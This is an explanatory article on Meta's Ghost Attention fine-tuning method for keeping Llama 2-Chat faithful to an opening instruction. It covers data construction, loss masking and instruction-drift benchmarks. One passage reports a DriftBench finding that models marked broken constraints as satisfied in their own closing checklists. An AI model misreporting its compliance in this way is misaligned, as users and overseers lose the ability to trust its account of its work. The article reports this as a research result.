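# Ghost Attention (GAtt): training Llama 2-Chat to keep following its opening instructions

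## The problem: chat models that forget their first instruction

Ghost Attention (GAtt) is a fine-tuning method that trains a chat model to keep following an instruction given only once, at the start of a conversation. Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta introduced it in *Llama 2* (July 2023) as one step in making Llama 2-Chat, the dialogue version of the company's openly released language models. Despite its name, GAtt does not change the model's attention mechanism.

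Some instructions should hold for a whole conversation. A user who asks for short answers, or tells the model to "act as" a public figure, would expect the tenth reply to comply as well as the first. Touvron and colleagues report that Meta's early versions of Llama 2-Chat "tended to forget the initial instruction after a few turns of dialogue". A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply. A model told to play Napoleon, for example, would start in character but answer as an ordinary assistant a few questions later. The problem was not limited to Meta's early versions. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) later found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation in both LLaMA2-chat-70B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

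### What the model has in front of it

When a chat model "forgets" its first instruction, the instruction is usually still in the model's input. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words; Llama 2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 of them. It writes a reply one token at a time, and in an ordinary chat its only record of earlier turns is the transcript, which it receives as input for each new reply. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Llama 2's window holds 4,096 tokens, twice as many as its predecessor's.

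Without GAtt, the model stopped following its opening instruction even when that instruction was still in the context window. The dialogues Meta collected for training averaged 3.9 turns and about 800 tokens, a fifth of the window, so a few turns would leave plenty of room. Meta's later test dialogues, in which the model without GAtt lost track of the instruction, also fit in the window, at under 4,048 tokens each. This differs from the forgetting that happens when a long conversation overflows the window and the software drops the oldest text, including the opening instruction.

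Many such instructions come in a system message, also called a system prompt, which is text at the start of a conversation that sets the model's role, style or rules. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the Llama 2 format puts the system message inside the first user message, between its own pair of markers, and doesn't repeat it in later user messages. When the model writes its twentieth reply, nineteen earlier replies and nineteen more user messages have come after the one containing the system message.

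Distance matters because of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer (the type of neural network behind these models) draws on earlier text. To compute each new token, each of the network's many attention heads assigns a weight to every token so far. A head's weights add up to one, so each added token can reduce the instruction's share. If a head spread its weight evenly, a 25-token instruction would get a quarter of it in a 100-token transcript and a fortieth in a 1,000-token one. Real heads spread their weight unevenly, and training shapes how they do so, which is why fine-tuning might help.

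The role of attention in this forgetting is less settled than the name "Ghost Attention" might suggest. Li and colleagues cautiously conclude that attention decay over long exchanges plays a role. *SinkTrack* (2026) goes further and, citing earlier work, treats the drift of attention towards newly written tokens as a direct cause of lost instructions. Touvron and colleagues offer no separate diagnosis, but they say their method helps the attention focus and show one dialogue in which it appears to.

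### Where the problem arose in training

Llama 2-Chat began as a model that had only learned to continue text. Meta turned it into an assistant in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example replies. Meta stopped collecting examples at 27,540 because it found that a modest number of good examples worked better than millions of mediocre ones.

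The second stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compared two replies to the same prompt and picked the better one. Meta used more than a million of these comparisons to train reward models, which score a reply in the context of its conversation, and then trained the chat model to produce higher-scoring replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that SFT adjusts the model's prediction of each next token in an example, while RLHF works on the whole reply and teaches the model which kinds of reply are better or worse.

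Meta ran five rounds of RLHF and relied on rejection sampling for most of them. For each prompt, the current model generates several replies, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring reply becomes a new training example. The model is then fine-tuned on these examples, much as in SFT, except that the model generated them itself. GAtt adapts this process, and Meta first applied GAtt after the third round.

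Nothing in this recipe was designed to make an instruction last. The reward models' input included earlier turns, so a reply that broke character could in principle score lower. But the average dialogue had fewer than four turns, so the annotators' choices may have provided little information about how the model should reply in the tenth. This explanation is a guess, though it fits the pattern of a model that follows its instructions at first and later stops.

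### The obvious remedy and what it costs

If the model loses track of an instruction from twenty turns ago, one can repeat the instruction in every user message, so that a copy always comes right before the reply it applies to. This needs no training, and a short instruction adds little text to each message.

If a conversation has 20 turns, repeating a 25-token instruction, about one sentence, in every user message takes 500 tokens. Repeating a 200-token system message takes 4,000 of the 4,096 tokens in Llama 2's context window.

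| Instruction | Copies | Tokens used | Tokens left | Left per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 1 | 25 | 4,071 | about 204 |
| 25 tokens | 20 | 500 | 3,596 | about 180 |
| 200 tokens | 1 | 200 | 3,896 | about 195 |
| 200 tokens | 20 | 4,000 | 96 | about 5 |

Five tokens per turn, for question and answer together, is too few for a conversation. A system message of 200 tokens is also realistic. The one Meta gave Llama 2-Chat for human evaluations, which asks for helpful, safe and honest answers, has about 80 words and is probably a little over a hundred tokens. A developer who adds a persona, a few house rules and a required output format will quickly pass 200.

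Using turns of realistic length changes the result slightly. In Meta's preference data, a user message averaged about 31 tokens and a reply about 234, so a typical turn took about 265. At that rate, the window holds 15 turns if the 25-token instruction is stated once and 14 if it is repeated every turn. With the 200-token message, repetition reduces the number of turns from 14 to 8. Repetition is meant to keep the instruction in force throughout a long conversation, but it shortens the conversation that fits in the window.

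Repeating the instruction also uses computation and memory. Serving software normally caches its intermediate results for earlier tokens, so the model need not process the whole transcript again for each new token. But it must still process each extra copy once, and the copy occupies cache memory for the rest of the conversation. Context windows are much larger now than in 2023, so the space the copies take up matters less than it did for Llama 2, but larger windows don't reduce the computation and memory each copy needs.

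### Context distillation

Meta wanted to repeat the instruction only during training, not when the model was in use. An existing technique called context distillation did roughly that. It trains a model to behave as if a piece of prompt text were present when it isn't.

Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the technique in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) to address a problem similar to Meta's. They had found that a long prompt could make a plain language model act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations totalling 4,600 words, which must have filled more than half of their models' 8,192-token window. The researchers complained that it took up useful space, limited how long a prompt could be, and wasted compute and memory.

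Fine-tuning on the text of the prompt would have been simple, but it trains the model to predict more text like the prompt, rather than to make predictions as if the prompt were in its context. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts that 64 comes next, but a model fine-tuned on the list learns that text tends to look like counting, and does not predict 64 straight away.

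Context distillation aims for the first effect. The original model reads the prompt $C$ followed by some other text $X$, and at each position in $X$ it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A second copy of the model reads $X$ alone. Training pushes the second copy's probabilities towards the first's by minimising

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X|C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $p_0$ is the original model, $p_\theta$ is the copy in training, and $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two agree. The prompt $C$ stays fixed throughout, and $X$ comes from a large body of ordinary text. When Anthropic used the method again the next year, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a model with 52 billion parameters supplied the targets,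 and the researchers stored only its 50 most probable tokens at each position.

Distillation worked almost as well as prompting. Distilled and prompted models produced similarly low levels of toxic text. In head-to-head comparisons, however, contractors preferred the model with the full prompt about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues read as weak evidence that the distilled model was slightly worse.

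The Llama 2 paper gives two different sources for context distillation. Where it introduces GAtt, it credits the technique to Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*. Askell's paper had described the idea first, a year before *Constitutional AI* appeared in December 2022. The main text of *Constitutional AI* mentions context distillation only to say that the researchers had dropped it because it helped little compared with reinforcement learning. In its safety section, the Llama 2 paper credits Askell's paper instead and calls the procedure similar to GAtt. Later work also traces the method to Askell, including *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), which cites *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) as well. The first citation may be a slip for the other Bai paper of 2022, which reused Askell's recipe. It may instead refer to the supervised stage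 of *Constitutional AI*, in which a model rewrites its replies with a written principle in view and is then fine-tuned on the original questions and rewritten replies, without the principle. This works in the same way as context distillation, even if the researchers did not use that name for it.

Meta's safety training used a simpler variant. The researchers put a line such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a hostile prompt, let the model write a reply, and then fine-tuned it to give that reply to the same prompt without the line. The model learned from the text of the reply and did not have to match a table of probabilities. The added line could make an already good reply vaguer, because the model relied too heavily on the line. Meta therefore kept a distilled reply only where the safety reward model scored it above the original.

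Both versions remove the instruction, which suits a rule that should apply to everyone but not a role that each user chooses. A model trained to always play Napoleon is no use to someone who wants answers in French. GAtt leaves the instruction in the first message and distils away only the repeats. It takes a reply that the model wrote with the instruction in every user message, and trains the model to give that reply when the instruction appears only in the first. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that context distillation can, in theory, at best match the original model with its prompt. The same limit probably applies to GAtt, so it should not be expected to hold a model to its instruction better than plain repetition does. GAtt aims to match repetition with a single copy of the instruction, so that the long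 system message takes up 200 tokens instead of 4,000 when someone uses the trained model.

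## How to build the training data and mask the loss

GAtt changes the text the model trains on and which tokens count towards the loss. The Llama 2 paper describes the method in a few paragraphs, with no code and no formula for the loss, so anyone reproducing it has to reconstruct some of the steps.

### The procedure

Touvron and colleagues start from a set of dialogues with several turns each. Making one training example and using it takes seven steps:

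1. Take a dialogue $[u_1, a_1, \dots, u_n, a_n]$, where $u_i$ is the user's message in turn $i$ and $a_i$ is the assistant's reply.
2. Choose an instruction $c$ that should hold throughout, such as "Act as Napoleon."
3. Attach $c$ to every user message.
4. Give this transcript, up to the last user message, to the latest RLHF version of the chat model and let it write a new final reply, $y$.
5. Delete $c$ from every user message except the first.
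6. Set the loss to zero on every token that comes before $y$.
7. Fine-tune the chat model on the result.

In step 4 the model reads a transcript with $n$ copies of the instruction, and its reply is a sample from the probabilities it assigns after reading it:

$$x_{\text{rep}} = [\,c+u_1,\ a_1,\ c+u_2,\ a_2,\ \dots,\ c+u_n\,], \qquad y \sim \pi_{\text{RLHF}}(\,\cdot \mid x_{\text{rep}})$$

Here the plus sign joins two pieces of text. In step 7 the model reads a transcript with one copy:

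$$x_{\text{once}} = [\,c+u_1,\ a_1,\ u_2,\ a_2,\ \dots,\ u_n\,]$$

Let $z$ be the full training text, $x_{\text{once}}$ followed by $y$. The loss is then

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i m_i \,\log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid z_{<i})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $z_{<i}$ is all the text before token $i$, and the mask $m_i$ is 1 on the tokens of $y$ and 0 everywhere else. Minimising it makes the reply that the model wrote after $n$ reminders more probable after a single one.

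Touvron and colleagues call the sampling "analogous to Rejection Sampling", which suggests that they kept the best of several replies. They don't say how many replies they sampled, or whether the reward model scored the version of the dialogue with the instruction repeated. The reward model's input should include the instruction at least once, because otherwise a reply in Napoleon's voice may score as a strange answer to an ordinary question. Meta's general practice for rejection sampling offers some defaults. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated samples, and the smaller models trained on its output. The best sampling temperature (which controls how varied the replies are) was 1.2 to 1.3 for an RLHF model producing between 10 and 100 candidates.

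### Where the instruction sits in a Llama 2 prompt

Deleting the later copies of the instruction leaves an ordinary Llama 2 chat with a system message. In the format described in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, each turn consists of a start token, the user's message between opening and closing instruction tags, the reply, and an end token. In the first turn, the system message goes inside its own pair of system tags, between the opening instruction tag and the user's question.

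"The instruction in the first user message" and "the system message" can therefore refer to the same text in the same place. The paper mentions the "final system message for the training data", which suggests that Meta put its instructions between the system tags. A user who types "Act as Napoleon" at the start of a chat produces a slightly different prompt that lacks those tags. The training probably carries over to that prompt, but the paper does not compare the two.

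Each tag also takes up several tokens. The documentation for PyTorch's *Llama2Tokenizer* explains that the tags have no token numbers of their own and that the tokenizer splits them up like normal text, although Meta's page lists them as special tokens. hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas* prints the token numbers for a short Llama 2 chat, in which the opening instruction tag takes three tokens, the closing one takes four, and the two system tags with their line breaks take thirteen in total. With one start token and one end token, the formatting takes 22 tokens in a first turn with a system message and 9 in each later turn.

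### A worked example

Suppose a dataset contains a dialogue with three questions. The user asks "Where were you born?" and the assistant answers "I am a computer program, so I was never born." The user then asks "What do you do on Sunday?" and gets the answer "I have no days off, so I answer questions." Finally, the user asks "Who was your first wife?" and the assistant replies that it has never married.

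Suppose the instruction is "Act as Napoleon." GAtt discards the final reply and adds the instruction to all three questions. The first copy goes between the system tags, and the other two go before their questions as plain text, though this placement is a guess at Meta's layout. With the instruction repeated right before the last question, the model writes a new final reply: "Josephine. I put the crown on her head myself." GAtt then removes the second and third copies of the instruction, and the example is ready for training.

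The table counts the tokens, including formatting. The formatting counts follow the hamel.dev chat, and the lengths of the messages themselves are estimates.

| Part of the transcript | Tokens when sampling | Tokens when training | Tokens with loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user message, with system message | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| First reply | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Second user message | 21 | 15 | 0 |
| Second reply | 12 | 12 | 0 |
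| Third user message | 20 | 14 | 0 |
| New third reply | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 111 | 99 | 13 |

The model reads 98 tokens before it generates the new reply. In training, only 86 tokens precede that reply, because two copies of the instruction, 12 tokens in total, have been deleted. The training example has 99 tokens, of which 13 count toward the loss. Twelve are the words of the reply, and the other is the end token, which teaches the model to stop there.

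### Why the earlier replies carry no loss

Meta's ordinary supervised fine-tuning already masked the user's prompt by setting its loss to zero, so the model trained only on the answer. GAtt also masks the assistant's earlier answers.

If only the user messages in the Napoleon example were masked, 38 tokens would carry loss, and 25 of them would belong to the two old replies. In those replies, an assistant told to act as Napoleon calls itself a computer program and talks about answering questions. Training on them would teach the model to disobey its instruction, starting with the first reply, where Llama 2-Chat had no trouble before. Touvron and colleagues write that a "mismatch" between the intermediate assistant messages and the new sample "could hurt the training", but they do not report a run without the mask to show how much.

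The loss mask leaves the earlier replies in the input, and the model draws on them when it predicts the last reply. Training the model to make that reply more likely also adjusts the computations at every earlier position, including those for the instruction. Fine-tuning can therefore change how much weight the attention heads give to the instruction without changing the mechanism that computes those weights. *Understanding Ghost Attention in LLaMa 2* (Gunton, 2024) makes a similar point, that GAtt gives self-attention better data rather than replacing it.

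All of this assumes that the earlier replies come from the original dialogue, which the paper does not state explicitly. Another possible reading is that the model rewrites every reply in order, each time with the instruction in the latest user message, so that every reply follows the instruction.

The wording suggests that the earlier replies are the original ones. After the sampling step, Touvron and colleagues say they have "a context-dialogue and the sample", which sounds like one new reply per dialogue, and Gunton reads it that way too. If the model had rewritten every reply, the earlier ones would agree with the last one, and masking them would throw away good training data. The paper's explanation of the mismatch fits this reading less well. It attributes the mismatch to deleting the later copies of the instruction, but the original replies would clash with the new one even if all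 the copies stayed in. The same sentence also equates "the system message" with the intermediate assistant messages, which can't be literally right, so its wording may be imprecise.

With the original replies, the model trains on transcripts in which the assistant ignores its instruction for several turns and then suddenly obeys. That history is harder than one a working model should meet in use, since *SysBench* (2024) found that models follow a system message better when correct replies replace their own earlier ones. Training on it may make GAtt more robust by teaching the model to recover after a lapse. But the training data then contains few or no examples of the normal case, a long conversation in which the assistant has stayed in character throughout.

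Someone repeating the work could rewrite every reply instead. This takes $n$ rounds of sampling per dialogue rather than one, but every reply could then carry loss. Developers currently use both loss on every reply and loss on only the last. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two fine-tuned versions of one language model. The version that answers directly trains on every assistant turn. The version that writes out its reasoning first trains only on the last turn, with up to five examples from each conversation, each ending at a different reply. The reasoning version used about 167 billion training tokens, compared with 47 billion for the direct version, though its examples also contained the reasoning. The report doesn't isolate the effect of the mask.

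The same unfolding would suit GAtt. Cutting a ten-turn dialogue after each reply from the second to the tenth gives nine examples, with the instruction one to nine turns back. Each example needs its own sampled reply.

A softer option is to reduce the loss on doubtful text rather than remove it. *ReSURE* (2025) keeps running statistics of the loss at each dialogue depth and uses them to weight each training sample. This is probably a poor substitute for GAtt's mask. "I am a computer program" is a typical thing for a chat model to say, so its loss would look normal and the weighting would be unlikely to reduce it much.

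### The instructions Meta used

Meta built its training instructions from hobbies ("You enjoy e.g. Tennis"), languages ("Speak in e.g. French") and public figures ("Act as e.g. Napoleon"). It combined these at random to make the instructions more complex and varied, so a single instruction could tell the model to act as Napoleon, enjoy tennis and speak French. The instructions did not include format rules, length limits or prohibitions.

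Touvron and colleagues used Llama 2-Chat itself to generate the lists of hobbies and public figures, to avoid asking it to play someone absent from its training data. The sampled reply for such a person would be vague or invented, and fine-tuning on it would train the model to give vague or invented replies. The drawback is that the lists probably lean towards famous people. A company's made-up mascot is a different kind of persona, because the model has to take every fact about it from the system message.

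Half the time, Meta also shortened the instruction, for example from "Always act as Napoleon from now" to "Figure: Napoleon." This saves only a token or two, so the purpose was probably to stop the model from depending on one phrasing. According to the paper, Meta made this change when constructing the final system message for training. If so, the model wrote each reply after reading the full instruction, then learned to give the same reply after reading the shortened version without the repeats.

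Instructions that assign a hobby raise a practical problem that the paper does not discuss. Almost any reply can be in French or in Napoleon's voice, but a love of tennis is irrelevant to a question about tax forms. If the last question is unrelated to the hobby, a good reply won't mention it, and the example teaches the model nothing about remembering it. Worse, the sampler might add tennis to the answer anyway because the reminder comes just before it in the prompt. A careful builder would pick dialogues that end with a relevant question, or write one.

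Meta does not explain why it waited until after the third round of RLHF to apply GAtt. It may be because the model generating the samples has to be good at following a repeated instruction, since any lapses end up in the training data. Meta trained the third-round model only on samples from the previous version, and this narrow data made it worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. In later rounds, Meta fixed this by adding the best samples from all earlier versions. Meta does not say whether it kept the GAtt examples in the training data for the fourth and fifth rounds.

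### What the paper leaves open

Touvron and colleagues do not give the number of GAtt examples, their share of the fine-tuning data, or the source of the dialogues, and they published no code for building the examples. Meta's ordinary fine-tuning settings are a reasonable place to start: a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ with a cosine schedule, a weight decay of 0.1, batches of 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens, and two passes over the data. The only guide to dataset size is the 27,540 examples that Meta collected for general supervised fine-tuning. GAtt may need fewer because it teaches one narrow behavior.

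The length of the dialogues matters too. If Meta used conversations as short as those in its preference data, most examples had the instruction only two or three turns back. Anyone who needs it to last for 20 turns should probably include some dialogues of that length. But during sampling, the dialogue has to fit in the context window with the instruction repeated in every user message. With a 200-token system message, that allows about 8 typical turns, which is the limit GAtt is meant to remove. Repeating the instruction only in the last user message, where it is probably most useful, might avoid this, but the paper does not test that. Newer models with larger context windows rarely have this problem.

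Another choice is how to average the loss. The *Megrez2 Technical Report* (2025) describes dividing each turn's loss by the number of tokens in that turn, rather than by the length of the whole sequence, and reports better accuracy in complex conversations. The choice could matter a lot for GAtt because so few tokens carry loss. If the code divides by the full sequence length, the reply about Josephine gets about one-fortieth of the weight at the end of a 4,000-token transcript that it gets at the end of the 99-token one. Long conversations would then have the least influence on the model, even though they are where training is most needed.

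Training code has to apply the mask token by token, so it needs the exact start and end of each message. But because of how Llama 2's tokenizer handles spaces, encoding two pieces of text separately and joining them can give different tokens from encoding them together. hamel.dev shows two common tools encoding the same Llama 2 chat into sequences that differ as early as the second token, although the printed text differs only by a space. PyTorch's tokenizer works around this problem and gives each message a "masked" setting, which for GAtt should be on for every message except the last reply. PyTorch also has a ready-made template for the tags, which its developers took from Meta's inference code.

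Most mistakes in this process would still let the training loss fall and would show up later, in the model's behaviour. The symptoms below are predictions from how the method works, since Meta reports no failed runs.

| Mistake | Likely symptom |
|---|---|
| Leaving loss on the original earlier replies | The model ignores the instruction from its first reply |
| Leaving the later copies of the instruction in the training text | The model obeys when users repeat the instruction and still drifts when they don't |
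| Deleting the first copy as well | The model takes on personas or languages that nobody asked for |
| Keeping sampled replies that disobey | Adherence barely improves, or gets worse |
| Masking the end token | Replies run on too long |
| Using different tags in training and in use | The model does well in tests with the training format and worse in the product |
| Adding too many GAtt examples | Role-play improves while other skills decline |

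A quick check before training catches several of these mistakes. It involves turning the tokens that carry loss in a few dozen examples back into text and reading that text next to the full transcripts. Each example should have exactly one instruction, at the start, and the text with loss should be one complete reply, including the end token, that obeys the instruction.

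## How to test whether an instruction lasts, and what the tests found

Finding out whether a trained model keeps following its instruction requires testing the model, because reading the training examples only shows whether they are well formed. In a recall test, the model has to state the instruction or a fact in it. An adherence test checks whether the model's ordinary replies follow the instruction without a reminder. Meta's main test of GAtt was mostly a recall test, and the results for adherence look less certain.

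### Meta's test

In the first message, Touvron and colleagues told Llama 2-Chat to play a public figure or have a certain hobby. In later turns they asked questions such as "What is your name?" and "What is your favorite hobby?", and human evaluators judged the answers.

| Turn | Correct without GAtt | Correct with GAtt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 0% | 100% |

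Chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap this wide. The perfect score is more reliable the more dialogues were tested, but the appendix does not give the number. A score of 10% suggests at least ten. With exactly ten, a perfect score would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. With a hundred, the limit would be about 3%.

Meta reports in the main text that GAtt is consistent for "20+ turns", but the evaluators stopped at turn 20. To fit in the context window, the 20-turn dialogues must have averaged about 200 tokens per turn or less, compared with about 265 in Meta's preference data. The table also lists only even-numbered turns. Meta may have counted each message as a turn here, which would make turn 20 the tenth reply, although the paper's description of the method counts a user message and its reply as one turn.

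The questions made the test easier. Asking a model its name cues the persona, and a model that answers "Napoleon" may have explained income tax a moment earlier in the voice of an ordinary assistant. The baseline's zeros are also ambiguous, since a model that has dropped its role would probably answer that it is an AI assistant even if it could still quote the first message on request. Instructions to speak French would have been more informative, because any reply shows whether the model is following them, whatever the question. Meta trained on such instructions but counted only public figures and hobbies in this test.

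Two further examples come closer to testing adherence. Meta tried instructions that were absent from the GAtt training data, "Always answer with Haiku" and "answer in one sentence only", and the model complied at every turn in the published dialogues. These dialogues suggest that the training carries over to other kinds of instruction, but Meta gives no success rate and no comparison with a model without GAtt training.

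Meta first applied GAtt to Llama 1, which it pretrained with a window of 2,048 tokens and then fine-tuned on texts of up to 4,096. Touvron and colleagues write that this model "arguably managed to understand attributes beyond this window". They give no figures, and the fine-tuning on longer texts may explain the result just as well as GAtt.

### Drift in the released model

To measure the drift in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, Li and colleagues wrote 100 system messages in five categories: multiple-choice answers, the character the model plays, answer format, facts to memorise, and the language to reply in. They paired each message with a probe question and a short program that scores the answer from 0 to 1. For "Always reply in French", the program uses a language detector to return the probability that the answer is in French.

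Two copies of the same model, each with its own system message, then talked to each other for eight rounds. A round, or turn, is one message from each copy. After the conversation, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with the probe question and had the tested copy answer again. The probe never became part of the conversation, so it could not remind the model of its instruction in later rounds.

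Llama 2-Chat's scores, averaged over 200 conversations with random pairs of system messages, fell as the conversation went on. GPT-3.5 kept to its instructions better but still lost about 10%. The tested copy also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could only infer from the partner's messages. For example, a model told to answer in French might become more and more cheerful when talking to a partner told to be joyful.

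### Why the two results differ

Meta's perfect score over 20 turns and the decline Li found within eight can both be right. Li's programs mostly scored adherence, and some of the probes worked against the instruction. For example, the probe for a system message demanding joy was "Describe the most disappointing experience you had." An instruction is easier to follow when answering a question like "What is your name?"

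The partner's competing persona is a less likely explanation for the drift. Li and colleagues repeated the test with an empty system message for the partner and concluded that the partner's instruction was not the cause. The instruction may still have contributed, since the tested copy readily picked up its partner's style.

The instructions also differed, since Meta's GAtt training had no counterpart to Li's answer formats and multiple-choice replies. Li's category of memorised facts would be the fairest comparison with Meta's test, but the paper averages the five categories and gives no separate result for it. If scores for facts stayed high while scores for formats fell, the two studies would agree. Anyone could check this, because Li and colleagues released their prompts, probes and scoring programs.

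It is also unclear whether GAtt's effect survived the two later rounds of RLHF and reached the released model. Meta's baseline without GAtt fell from 100% to 10% within two turns, while Li and colleagues describe a gradual loss in the released model, which might mean that it kept some of the benefit. This is weak evidence, because the two tests score different things. Li and colleagues did not compare models with and without GAtt, so their results show that the released Llama 2-Chat drifts, but not how much worse it would have been without the method.

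### Models that can recite a constraint and still break it

Later work shows how much recall and adherence can differ. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) introduced DriftBench, a test in which a model develops a research proposal over six turns. Each of its 38 briefs sets five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget limit, and the user keeps making requests like "Make it more novel." After each of the first five turns, DriftBench prompts the model to restate the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation.

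The models could nearly always restate the constraints. In all 1,423 multi-turn runs where the last restatement was not cut off by an output limit, it was at least 80% accurate. This is unsurprising because the brief was still in the context window, and the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of it. Kruthof then counted the runs under pressure in which a model restated the constraints correctly but broke or stretched at least one in its final proposal. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the rate ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B, and four of the seven models exceeded 50%.

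These percentages depend heavily on the judge. When GPT-5.4 scored the same runs, every model's rate rose, to between 42.1% and 98.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Llama as the worst. The measure also counts small departures. Under the Opus judge, 91.1% of the offending runs only stretched a constraint. A more cautious estimate comes from human raters, who did not know which model or condition they were judging. They found an outright violation in 36.6% of the pressured runs they rated, compared with 7.7% of single-turn runs.

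Some of these failures also occurred before any drift could begin. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite broke or stretched a constraint in 42.1% of runs at the first turn, 78.9% at the second and 86.8% by the fifth. Measuring drift therefore requires a score from the start of the conversation as well as the end.

The user's requests harmed adherence more than the length of the conversation alone. Pressure from the user lowered adherence by about a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with conversations in which the user only wrote "Continue." A test of GAtt that fills the middle of the conversation with harmless small talk would miss failures caused by later requests that work against the first instruction. Reminders helped only some models. Asking for the brief again after the second and fourth turns cut the rate from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B but barely changed it for Llama-3.3-70B.

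Asking a current model to recall its instruction is probably too easy a test to be useful. Asking it whether it has complied is no better. In DriftBench, when a model's closing checklist mentioned a constraint that the proposal had broken or stretched, the model marked it as satisfied in 223 of 229 cases.

### Changing the instruction midway

In every GAtt training example, one instruction holds from the first turn to the last. The model could learn from this that the first instruction always takes priority, and it might keep answering as Napoleon even after a user writes "Stop being Napoleon". Touvron and colleagues suggest adding training conversations in which the system message changes, but they leave this to future work.

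*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvolIF, a benchmark in which a simulated user adds, alters and removes instructions, switches topic and returns to earlier topics. For example, the user might ask for a text with three bullet points and later raise the number to five. The conversation ends when the model fails three turns in a row, so better models have longer conversations.

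GPT-5 did best of ten models. Its conversations lasted 19.3 turns on average, and it satisfied every current instruction in 14.1 of those turns. Llama-4-Maverick did worst, with 3.9 fully correct turns. The stability score is the average share of turns in a conversation that were fully correct. GPT-5 scored 66.4%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 60.8%. The maximum is below 100% because every completed conversation ends with three failures. For a conversation of 19 turns, it would be about 84%.

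After failing a turn, GPT-5 got the next one right only 29% of the time, and the other models did worse. GAtt might help if it teaches a model to recover after a lapse, but nobody appears to have tested whether it does. A model that handles long texts well may still fail to keep following instructions. Stability had a correlation of only 0.35 with scores on a long-context benchmark, though this covered just five models, too few to say much.

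Some EvolIF failures occur because the instruction is hard to follow even in a single reply. On average, models avoided forbidden words in 89% of cases but used a keyword an exact number of times, one of these harder tasks, in only 36%. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of conversation length. In simulated conversations with constraints taken from real conversations, accuracy fell by more than 11% as the conversation grew, even when the model had only one constraint to follow. When the user added or replaced constraints during the conversation, accuracy fell by more than 9%.

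Long conversations are still difficult for newer models. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 model configurations from mid-2026 on Chinese dialogues of 12 to 76 turns. In one task, the user mentions early on that there is cat hair on the couch, then asks for flower recommendations more than 40 turns later. A good answer leaves out lilies and other flowers that are poisonous to cats. Another group of tasks requires the model to use the latest version of details, such as a price, that the user has revised several times. The first two columns of scores below give partial credit. The last column covers all six kinds of task in the benchmark and shows how often a reply met every requirement.

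| Model | Early constraint | Revised details | Every requirement met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.2% | 84.9% | 41.1% |
| Grok 4.5 | 48.9% | 90.0% | 39.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.0% | 80.2% | 35.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.0% | 53.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.2% | 74.9% | 30.4% |

Grok 4.5 was the best at tracking revisions but much weaker at applying an early remark, while Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the opposite pattern. Training that improves one of these skills may therefore not improve the other. The scores probably understate the models' everyday performance, because Ye and colleagues chose the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty.

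Gupta, Siegel and Ayestaran (2026) report in *MultiChallenge Update* that retaining instructions is one of the two areas where newer models improved most on the benchmark run by the data company Scale. Models remained much weaker at revising their own earlier drafts. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score in March 2026, at 65.67. The update revised 54 tasks and replaced the judge, so its scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

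### A test for GAtt

None of these benchmarks compares the same model with and without GAtt, and Meta's comparison covers only direct questions. The following procedure would extend that comparison beyond direct questions with little extra work.

1. Start from one checkpoint and fine-tune two copies on the same dialogues for the same number of steps. Only one copy gets the GAtt examples. The other gets ordinary final replies to the same conversations, so that any difference comes from the method and not from extra training. As a third condition, run the original checkpoint with the instruction repeated in every user message, since GAtt tries to match that result. *DIAL* (2026), which presents a method for adjusting how strongly a model expresses a trait, includes a similar comparison. One of its fine-tuned models lost the trait from the second turn on when its condition appeared only in the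 first, a failure that a test with constant repetition could not reveal.

2. Choose instructions that a program can check, such as a reply language, a length limit or a forbidden word. Include some kinds that the training data did not cover. For personas and other instructions that need judgement, use two judge models from different companies and have people rate a sample.

3. Measure adherence with ordinary questions that do not mention the instruction. Ask each one in a separate copy of the conversation, as Li and colleagues did, because an answer like "I am Napoleon" would otherwise stay in the transcript and act as a reminder. Test recall in another copy. If recall holds while adherence falls, the model still has access to the instruction and is failing to apply it.

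4. Test at turns 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, or as far as the context window allows, and go well beyond the longest training dialogue. Give both models the same user messages, some of which should pull against the instruction. Report the token count at each point and the change from the first turn as well as the final score. Detecting a difference between 90% and 95% adherence takes roughly 430 independent dialogues per model.

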